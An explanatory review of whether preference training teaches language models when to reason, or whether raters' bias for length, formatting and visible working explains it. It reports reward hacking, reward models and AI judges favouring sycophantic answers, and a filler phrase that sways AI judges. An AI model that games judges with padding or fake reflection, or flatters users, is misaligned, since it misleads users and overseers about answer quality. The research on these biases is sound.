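# Length and formatting bias as a rival explanation for models that seem to have learned when to reason

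## What would it mean for preference training to teach a model when to reason?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next short chunk, called a token. The ones people use as assistants have been trained further to answer questions. An assistant will usually write out its reasoning step by step before answering a word problem, but if asked for the capital of France, it will usually just say Paris.

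This tendency to reason on some prompts and answer directly on others is the model's reasoning policy. It may be a learned judgement about when reasoning is worthwhile. But much of the further training rewards responses that people or other AI systems prefer, and those raters may like long, tidy, worked-out answers for their own sake. A model trained on their preferences could develop much the same policy without learning when reasoning is worthwhile.

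In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded an early case of a model reasoning without being told to. They asked ChatGPT how many blocks in a tower of 32 are red if 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. They did not tell it how to answer, but it set up an equation and reached the right number, 20. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, replied "16 red blocks" with no working.

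But ChatGPT did not always reason when reasoning would have helped. In another puzzle, three players swap coloured balls, and ChatGPT had to say who ended up with which. It answered at once and got it wrong. When the researchers added the phrase "Let's think step by step", it followed the swaps and got it right. The phrase raised accuracy from 27.7% to 58.9% over 750 puzzles of this type, and from about 3% to 70.4% on a task of joining the last letters of words. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy barely changed (75.8% without the phrase, 74.4% with it), since ChatGPT was already writing out steps there. So ChatGPT had an inconsistent policy for when to reason, which must have come from its training.

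### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" by continuing with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling in a quiz sheet.

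In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. The model picks up whatever habits the responses have. If the sample answers to maths questions show working and the sample answers to geography questions do not, the model will tend to do the same, and nothing in this stage measures whether the working helped. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that fine-tuning on worked examples makes responses more step-by-step. This tendency can be strong enough to override an instruction. A.X K2 lets the user choose between thinking and non-thinking modes, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the long thinking examples could dominate training until the model reasoned even when the user had chosen the non-thinking mode. To counter this, the developers paired every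 prompt with both kinds of response, so that only the mode instruction distinguished them.

In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that later work built on. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, then had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for each response, to predict which response the contractors would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its responses scored highly.

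The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would leave all the predictions as they were.

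To fit the reward model, the developer takes each recorded comparison and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. If the reward model already puts the chosen response two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it has the order backwards by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores hard the other way. The loss has no term for why the rater chose as they did. Any feature that tends to mark the winner, whether that is a correct answer or a numbered list, can earn points. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

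The model then trains to maximise the score, with a brake:

$$\text{average of } r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over responses the new model writes. A response that is now ten times as likely as before therefore contributes about 2.3β to the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which leaves less room to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because optimizing an imperfect score too far leads to responses that exploit its imperfections. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives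 the exact solution to this trade-off, which still depends on how likely the starting model was to write each response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit reward. Either method can teach the model a preference that is present in the comparison data.

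In both versions, the judgement normally applies to the whole response. The decision to start with "Let R be the number of red blocks" shares in whatever credit that response receives, and nobody rates it separately.

### Rewards for taste and rewards for correctness

Some tasks do not need a rater. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and the result can serve as the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste against a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgement against a program.

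Using a checker is attractive partly because it doesn't reward style. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the method as reducing reward-model bias, because a fixed check of the answer replaces the learned score. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for avoiding a reward model, which is that its noise could dominate what the model learns. Lambert reports that developers who use verified rewards often drop the KL penalty as well, since the reward is harder to exploit.

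Verified rewards, however, are imperfect evidence that reasoning helps. Many developers add a small bonus for putting reasoning between the right markers before the answer, which rewards reasoning whether or not it helped. The training algorithm's arithmetic can also favor longer responses. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, originally had a bias that inflated length, which Verma credits a later variant with removing.

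Few assistants are trained with only one kind of reward. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model first on maths, puzzles and code with verified rewards, then in a short preference phase for chat and style. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, combined both kinds of reward. Anyone who looks only at the released model cannot tell which stage produced a given habit.

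### What the rater sees, and what the model chooses

ChatGPT's working on the block puzzle was visible reasoning, because it was part of the answer and a rater comparing two answers would have read it. Many recent models also write a separate thought section first. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual format, in which special markers open and close the reasoning before the final answer. That section is hidden reasoning if the developer removes it before the rater scores the response, even if users can still read it. A rater who sees only the final answer cannot directly reward the length or look of hidden reasoning, so a preference for worked-out text could affect it only indirectly.

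Whether to reason is also a different choice from how long to reason. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, use "concise thinking" for shortening the reasoning and "adaptive thinking" for starting it only on inputs that call for it. One measure of adaptive thinking is the share of queries on which a model begins a long chain of reasoning. A model could get this share right and still reason for too long once started, or keep its reasoning brief but apply it to every greeting. A switch that the user sets, as in A.X K2, is not evidence for or against a reasoning policy, because the user decides whether the model reasons.

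How much reasoning is worth doing depends heavily on the problem. Shim and colleagues gave each model three attempts per problem and counted a success if any was right. On GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, a maths model that writes short solutions succeeded 84.3% of the time with about 360 tokens per response, while a long-reasoning model from the same family succeeded 79.4% of the time with 590. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard American competition, the short-solution model succeeded 22.7% of the time with about 1,060 tokens, and the long-reasoning model 46.0% with about 14,200. The reversal is large, although the two models had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

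For a single model, the cleaner measure is the reasoning gain, which is how much better its answer to a given prompt is with reasoning than without. The gain can be zero or negative. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the step-by-step phrase lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 73.2% to 68.3%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized step-by-step prompting, had already suggested that the benefit is largest for large models on hard problems with several steps.

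Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, built a training method around this quantity. For each maths problem, the model produces several answers with a thinking section and the same number without. The number of correct answers in each group sets the reward, with a slight bonus for the direct mode to save computation. Training then adjusts the model's choice of a single token, which opens the thinking section or skips it. No person or reward model judges how the answer reads. In a preliminary test on 500 problems, the model's own leaning at that token determined the mode. It answered 62 problems directly, at 93.6% accuracy, and reasoned on the rest. Overall accuracy was 83.8%, against 83.6% when it reasoned on everything.

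### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Ordinary preference training does not separate the quality of an answer from how it looks. A worked solution to a hard problem is more likely to be right than a bare guess, but it is also longer, has more structure, and looks like careful thought. A rater who picks it could be responding to any of these. The answer's appearance is therefore a confound, meaning a factor that varies with the supposed cause (here, better answers) and could produce the same effect by itself.

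Under the learned-policy explanation, the model reasons where reasoning improves its answers because training rewarded the improvement. On this account, raters chose the better response, which on certain kinds of prompt was more often the one that included reasoning, and the model learned to reason on those kinds of prompt.

According to the rater-bias explanation, the model reasons when doing so adds length (length bias), structure (format bias) or the look of reasoning (reasoning-appearance bias), which raters value more than the content warrants. Any gain in correctness is a by-product, and padding that looked the same would have earned the same reward.

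According to the imitation explanation, the model learns when to reason during fine-tuning, before preference training. It reasons where the example answers in its fine-tuning data contained reasoning, and preference training mostly leaves this pattern in place.

Chen and colleagues favoured something close to the third for ChatGPT, suggesting that its training had included arithmetic problems together with step-by-step instructions, and that it had memorised the instruction for questions of that type. The ball-swapping failures fit this well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT had learned in general when reasoning helps. They are also a little hard to explain if raters simply preferred visible working, since they should have preferred it for ball puzzles too. OpenAI has not published the training data, so this remains a conjecture.

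All of the explanations can be partly true of one model. Fine-tuning examples might first teach it to show its working on maths problems. Preference comparisons might then strengthen the habit because answers with working were more often correct, while the same raters' preference for longer answers might spread it to questions that don't need it. The mix of causes could differ between types of prompt.

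The proportions matter most when a model faces unfamiliar tasks. A policy that tracks the reasoning gain should carry over to tasks outside its training, and Kim and colleagues report that theirs, trained on maths, also adapted its reasoning on science and code. Copied habits may not carry over as well. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on following directions through city streets, in which the test replaced compass directions with left and right. Under the changed rules, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%. The experiment did not directly test choosing when to reason, but it gives some reason to expect an imitated reasoning policy to be brittle.

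A policy that tracks raters' tastes causes problems even on prompts like those it was trained on. Steps that add nothing to the answer waste computation and the user's time. More seriously, readers take visible working as a sign of care. If training has rewarded the appearance of careful work, a weak answer can have the same orderly steps as a strong one, and the steps no longer help readers tell them apart. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported a milder, related fault in their own model, which could give "long hedging answers to simple questions".

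## Do people prefer answers that are longer, more structured or show their reasoning?

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, provides a large public record of people's choices. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard using the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward models, but it gives each AI model a single score for all its answers.

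In the summer of 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tied for sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although people's experience elsewhere suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the presentation of the two answers to the regression:

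$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The $z$ terms measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, headings, lists and bold text, and the $\gamma$ terms are the weights of those differences in the votes. LMSYS estimates the strengths and weights together. Each $z$ starts as the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the weights are comparable.

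Length has by far the largest weight. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, appears to contain the latest numerical weights the site has published. They are 0.2381 for length, 0.0290 for headings, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold text. If the features were rescaled to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in relative length would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The same lead in headings would win less than 51%.

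Much of the apparent preference for formatting is confounded with length. In a 2024 analysis by LMSYS, lists had a weight of 0.111 when the regression controlled for formatting alone, but only 0.031 when it also controlled for length. Long answers tend to have more lists, so voters who seemed to prefer lists may mostly have been choosing long answers, or something else that comes with long answers.

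These weights have a small effect on any one vote, but adjusting for them moved some models a long way in the rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and the older Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model did not change. In the 2025 update, which also controlled for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that Llama version to optimise for human preference, according to an LMArena statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced.

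LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the weights as fairly stable up to July 2025, but they do vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary regression as the default for AI search, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena now publishes four of its leaderboards, including the main text one, both with and without style control.

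Users of a second platform showed similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an application in which users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally compare its response with another model's. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th in the rankings and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often replied in plain text, from 9th to 5th.

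### What a regression on votes cannot show

This evidence does not establish that voters preferred longer answers for their length. If voters prefer a worked solution to a guess because the solution is correct, the regression may still attribute their votes to length, since the solution is also longer. LMSYS gave this case, a chain-of-thought explanation on a reasoning question, as a well-known example of what its analysis could miss.

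The strength terms don't fix the problem, because they control only for a model's average quality. A model's answers vary in both length and quality from one prompt to the next, and its longer answers may be the ones that complete more of the task. Style control can also overcorrect. If a model wins votes by including details that readers need, part of the credit goes to length and the model's score drops.

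Worked solutions can hardly account for all of the preference for longer answers, though. On Scale AI's platform, reasoning tasks made up only 4.0% of prompts and coding 12.4%. Most of the rest were ordinary questions, chat and writing, where a longer answer may still be better for reasons other than containing a derivation.

Scale AI's data also show how hard these weights are to interpret. Its users preferred responses that took longer to load, even after the regression accounted for length and formatting, though they probably didn't enjoy the wait itself. Scale AI suggests that users subconsciously associate a long wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the responses could explain the result. For example, models that reason before replying are slower, and their responses may be better in ways the regression does not capture.

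*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed people's ratings of AI responses while controlling for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Length had the strongest association of any feature, although the study's survey of what people said they valued did not cover it. In later turns, participants rated two responses from the same model, and longer responses were still favoured, though with a smaller weight of 1.84. Differences between models cannot explain that result, but the longer response may still be the better one.

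The weight on length was also larger when the prompt was longer, and larger again in conversations about controversial topics. This is roughly what we would expect if people want more text when there is more to say, whereas a fixed preference for longer answers would not obviously produce this pattern.

### Longer explanations for the same answer

One way to test whether length affects people's choices is to change it and see whether the choices change. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried this with pairs of outputs constructed to differ in quality. In the original pairs, the better output was longer 99.3% of the time, and people picked the better output in 66.9% of comparisons. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the better ones, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again.

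*JudgmentBench* warns that halving the drop in the better output's win rate does not separate length bias from a response to better content, because a model that has to write more may also put in more useful analysis. If the switch had changed only length, half the drop would be the effect of length, since length would raise the win rate in the original pairs and lower it by the same amount in the switched ones.

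Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided part of this difficulty by having a model choose its answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question before a separate prompt asked for an explanation of that answer. In the experiment on length, 179 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the AI's answer was correct. Long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were 24 to 34 words. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how confident the wording was, and showed each question about equally often in each style.

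Participants were more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none. It was above 100 for short explanations compared with the bare statement.

The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 was moderate evidence for no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

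So added length can raise people's opinion of an answer without making it any better or easier to judge. This is closer to evidence of bias than the voting data, because the longer explanations could not have come with more accurate answers. But most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and an expert might have spotted a bad argument in a long explanation. Participants also judged the chance that a single answer was right, rather than choosing between two responses. A rater who finds the longer response more believable will probably also prefer it, but the experiment did not measure that.

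Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers to which the model gave a low probability. Participants could use information about correctness when the explanation contained it, but they responded to length even when it was uninformative.

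### Reasoning on display

Answers that show their reasoning are nearly always longer than answers that don't, so a preference for visible reasoning could just be length bias. An experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, gives some reason to think that length bias doesn't fully explain the preference.

Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, a participant saw ratings for education and experience, and ten past hiring decisions to learn from, then decided whether to hire. The participant then saw an AI recommendation and decided again, earning a small payment for each correct decision. For the last 20 of the 40 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have.

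The groups differed only in how much of the AI's reasoning they saw. One group watched a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another read a brief piece of reasoning. The last read an extensive version, which followed the brief one with two more lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | Accuracy gained once participants had the extra rating |
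|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

In the half of the study where participants and the AI had the same information, displayed reasoning raised agreement with the AI only slightly, and the increase for the brief version fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Following the AI was also sensible in that half, because the researchers had designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people. The second half is more troubling because participants who read the reasoning followed the AI about four points more often than those who saw the spinner, even though the reasoning could not have taken personality fit into account.

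The smaller gains in accuracy are consistent with the same explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it than the agreement rates. Displayed reasoning had already improved decisions modestly in the first half, which left less room for improvement in the second.

Brief and extensive reasoning had much the same effect. Chen, Gao and Liang found this surprising, because research on persuasion generally finds that more elaborate arguments persuade better. It also differs from the result on explanations, where longer ones were more convincing. The extensive version may have added little because it mostly gave more ways of reaching a conclusion that the reader had already seen supported. Reasoning-appearance bias is worth treating as separate from length bias, since a model could benefit from it by showing only a few lines of working.

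Agreeing with a recommendation is different from preferring one response to another. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 participants to rate AI responses separately and also rank them side by side. The participants imagined they were reporters using AI to choose a headline. Some responses explained the headline before giving it, some explained it afterwards, some gave a deliberately false explanation, and some only included a statement that the AI had thought carefully.

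Participants first rated each response by itself for competence, usefulness and trust. The style of explanation made no significant difference to any of the ratings. It made a clear difference when they then ranked groups of the responses by trustworthiness. Responses with an explanation ranked above the one that only claimed careful thought, even when the explanation was false, though false explanations ranked below honest ones.

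Among responses written without access to the author's earlier articles, participants ranked explanations before and after the headline about equally (p = 0.53). Only reasoning that comes before an answer can improve it, so a rater who likes an explanation equally well in either place is rewarding something other than that improvement.

The gap between ratings and rankings matters because preference training typically uses comparisons. Comparing two responses can bring out a preference that people would hardly notice when looking at one, and the training data record only which response won. If 60% of raters picked the version with an explanation, a reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score it about 0.4 points higher. Users of the finished assistant usually see a single answer and might have trusted it just as much without the explanation.

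That reading needs some caution because the separate ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences to show, and rankings may be more sensitive. The comparison also had an odd baseline, in which the AI claimed to have "thought long and deeply". Some participants commented that this claim made them trust the AI less, so explanations may have won partly because the alternative was irritating. Some participants gave the lack of an explanation as a reason to trust plain answers, while others gave it as a reason to distrust them.

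### When a preference is a bias

Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what the rater wanted. Someone who asks how a vaccine works may want five paragraphs, and would then be right to mark down a correct one-line reply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports a larger weight on length for longer prompts, probably in part because raters wanted longer answers to those prompts.

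Showing the working is useful in itself because it lets the reader check the answer. In the puzzle about the tower of 32 blocks, a reader who sees "4 blue, 8 yellow, 32 − 12 = 20 red" can confirm the answer in seconds, while a reader who sees only "20" has to solve the problem again. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, one student looked at the final answer first and read the steps if it matched hers. She also used the answer to work out whether she had set a problem up wrongly or made an arithmetic slip. A correct answer without steps would have been a worse response for her.

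Longer answers also seem to help people judge an answer, up to a point. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how accurately people answered questions after reading AI output that could be right or wrong. They did best with medium-length output, reaching 81% accuracy when the output was correct. Long output brought no comparable improvement over short output. When the output was wrong, accuracy ranged from about 25% to 54% depending on length. A rater who preferred a medium answer to a terse one might therefore be choosing well, but would benefit little from preferring even longer answers.

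The argument that showing reasoning is useful because people can check it also depends on whether they do. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), a study of a tool that displays a model's reasoning as an editable tree, most participants wanted to double-check the reasoning behind advice for their own lives. One said that reading it every time might not be practical. A rater who gives credit for reasoning because it could be checked, but doesn't check it, will also give credit to unsound reasoning.

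A preference for longer answers or visible reasoning stops looking legitimate when it persists without any benefit to the reader. Raters might keep the preference when the added text is padding, or hold it as strongly on a question with nothing to explain as on a difficult one. They might pick wrong answers that they would have rejected in a plainer form, or disown their choice once somebody pointed out the reason for it. The experiment on explanation length is partial evidence of such a preference, since participants became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hiring experiment is also partial evidence, since participants deferred more to an AI that they knew was missing something. Arena's votes don't show whether the preference is legitimate, because nobody recorded whether the extra text helped the voter.

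One way to apply the test is to plant errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors. Another way is to score the same responses on a separate standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for clinical answers and found that the preferred responses were systematically longer, but that higher preference scores went with lower scores on the criteria that mattered for safety. If longer answers contain more useful content, that could explain why they are preferred, but it would not by itself explain why the preferred answers did worse on safety.

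Even if readers have a good reason to prefer answers that show working, that preference does not establish that a model has learned when to reason. If readers want steps so that they can check them, then steps are part of a good answer, and rewarding them is not a mistake. But a model trained on that reward would learn to show working where readers like to see it, including on problems it could have solved without any. We could not necessarily tell from its choices where reasoning makes its answers more accurate.

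The most useful experiment would ask people to choose between a direct answer and one that shows its working, first when both are correct and then when both give the same wrong result. People who value working because they can check it should favour it more when it is sound and turn against it when it contains a visible mistake. People who like the look of working should favour it in both cases. A third version, with filler as long as the working, would show how much of the preference was for length alone. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison with human raters. The experiment on headlines by Sharma and colleagues comes closest, but a headline has no correct answer, so the two versions can't be matched for correctness.

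## Do reward models and AI judges have the same preferences?

In preference training, a reward model or an AI judge usually rates answers in place of people, so the model being trained learns to write answers that get high ratings. Those ratings may favor long or tidy answers about as much as people do, favor them more, or favor features that people don't.

Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short responses doesn't show whether it prefers length itself, because the long responses may also be better. The regressions on Arena votes have the same flaw.

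### Rewriting an answer twice

A better test comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*. They wanted to know how much a response's score would change if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same. A language model can rewrite a response to make it longer or more cheerful, but it tends to make other changes along the way, such as correcting the spelling. The RATE protocol cancels those side effects by rewriting twice:

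1. Take a response that lacks the feature, such as a short one.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to add the feature, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have the language model rewrite the new version to remove the feature again.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and subtract one score from the other, ignoring the original response.
5. Average the differences over many responses.

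For a prompt $x$ and a short response $y$, the estimated effect of length is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{long}(y)\big) - R\big(x, \text{short}(\text{long}(y))\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. If the response starts out long, the first rewrite shortens it and the second lengthens it again.

The researchers tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began "Great to see", had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite began with "It" again, but still had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed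 near zero as the researchers added more typos, while a single rewrite and a simple comparison of averages both became less accurate.

The side effects cancel only if they are about the same in both directions and if their effect on the score does not depend on the feature. Both conditions are plausible for spelling. Length is harder because the added text may be useful, as with the lengthened outputs in *JudgmentBench*, and rewriting twice does not solve that problem.

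Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much larger effects of length with simple averages than with double rewrites. They suggest that the models' apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple averaging. The developers of one model had tried to remove length bias. The improvement looked smaller with double rewrites, and the changes may also have introduced a penalty for complex answers.

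### People and models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the RATE protocol to make pairs of answers for both people and models to judge. One answer in each pair exaggerated one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For example, a plain answer about the benefits of exercise mentioned healthy blood pressure, while the version with more jargon used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

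Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and their majority vote was the human verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They measured how often each rater chose the exaggerated version, and how often a model's choice differed from the human majority on the same pair. Disagreement averaged 39.4%.

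Reward models were closest to people on structure, where they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. But both strongly favoured the structured version, which reward models preferred 89.5% of the time. Two raters who independently picked the list at random in 90% of pairs would disagree on 18%. So the low disagreement mostly reflects a shared preference for lists, and is weak evidence that reward models and people agree on when a list is useful.

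On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, compared with about half expected from a coin toss. People could call a pair a tie, which counted as a disagreement if the model chose the exaggerated version. Some of the disagreement may come from pairs where people saw little difference. Even so, reward models chose answers with jargon or vague claims much more often than people did.

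On sycophancy, reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on roughly 40% of pairs because they chose it on different questions. AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The AI judges disagreed with people most over length and vagueness. So a model trained with an AI judge could pick up different habits from one trained with a reward model, even if both raters were meant to represent the same people.

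Some of these preferences probably began as small tendencies in the reward models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one of the two responses was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

The Bradley-Terry model suggests one way such a small tendency could grow. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a lead of only about 0.18 points in reward. But if two answers are otherwise equal, any lead decides the choice, so a reward model that had learned the tendency perfectly would score the answer with jargon higher every time. The share of pairs that an answer wins therefore exaggerates how much the feature adds to the reward. The effect on a model in training depends on the size of the lead and on how easily the model can gain it.

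The researchers also tried to train the preferences away. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep rejecting it. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but by only 3.4 on length. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not been choosing the exaggerated version more often than people in the first place, so training them to reject it increased disagreement, by 4.7 and 3.8 points.

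The length results need the most caution. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about exercise adds specific advice, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day, and phrases like "muscular fortification". A rater might like the advice or dislike the wording, and either reaction would count as a response to length. With 100 pairs per feature, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

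### Phrases that imitate reflection

The five features did not include visible reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) came closer to it by accident in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, while studying position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

The AI judges chose between two answers to a question, using datasets that record which answer is better. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 85% of the time when the better answer came second, but 60% of the time when it came first. The gap was even larger for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that does not reason before answering, which scored 93% when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 70% when the better answer came second and 84% when it came first.

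The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek models had learned from a lot of text in which reasoning precedes a conclusion, and so treated the first answer as reasoning and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase contains no information about either answer, but it shifted the DeepSeek models' choices towards the second. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias.

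A follow-up by Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, reports the size of the effect on another of the datasets. The worse answer always came second, so a judge swayed by the phrase would make more mistakes.

| Judge | Reasons before deciding | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Yes | 52% | 42% |
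| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 43% | 38% |

The drop was 10 to 12 points for the judges that reason first and 4 to 5 for the others. But the starting accuracy differs by 24 points from the 73% that the earlier paper reported for DeepSeek-R1 on this dataset, in what appears to be the same arrangement, with the better answer first. That difference is unexplained, and it is about twice the size of the larger drop.

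*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, covers 17 judges. Phrases of this kind lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases on preference datasets, and typically by 2 to 9 points on factual questions. Judges that reason first changed their choices more often than those that do not. Results varied between individual judges. On 100 history questions, adding "let me think" lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini by 10 points and o1 by 6, but raised DeepSeek-R1's by 4.

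The worse answer always came second in these tests, so they cannot distinguish a preference for reflective language from a stronger preference for the second position. If the better answer had come second, the phrase might have improved accuracy. The phrase was also not part of either answer, so a response that says "let me think" in its own text might gain nothing from it.

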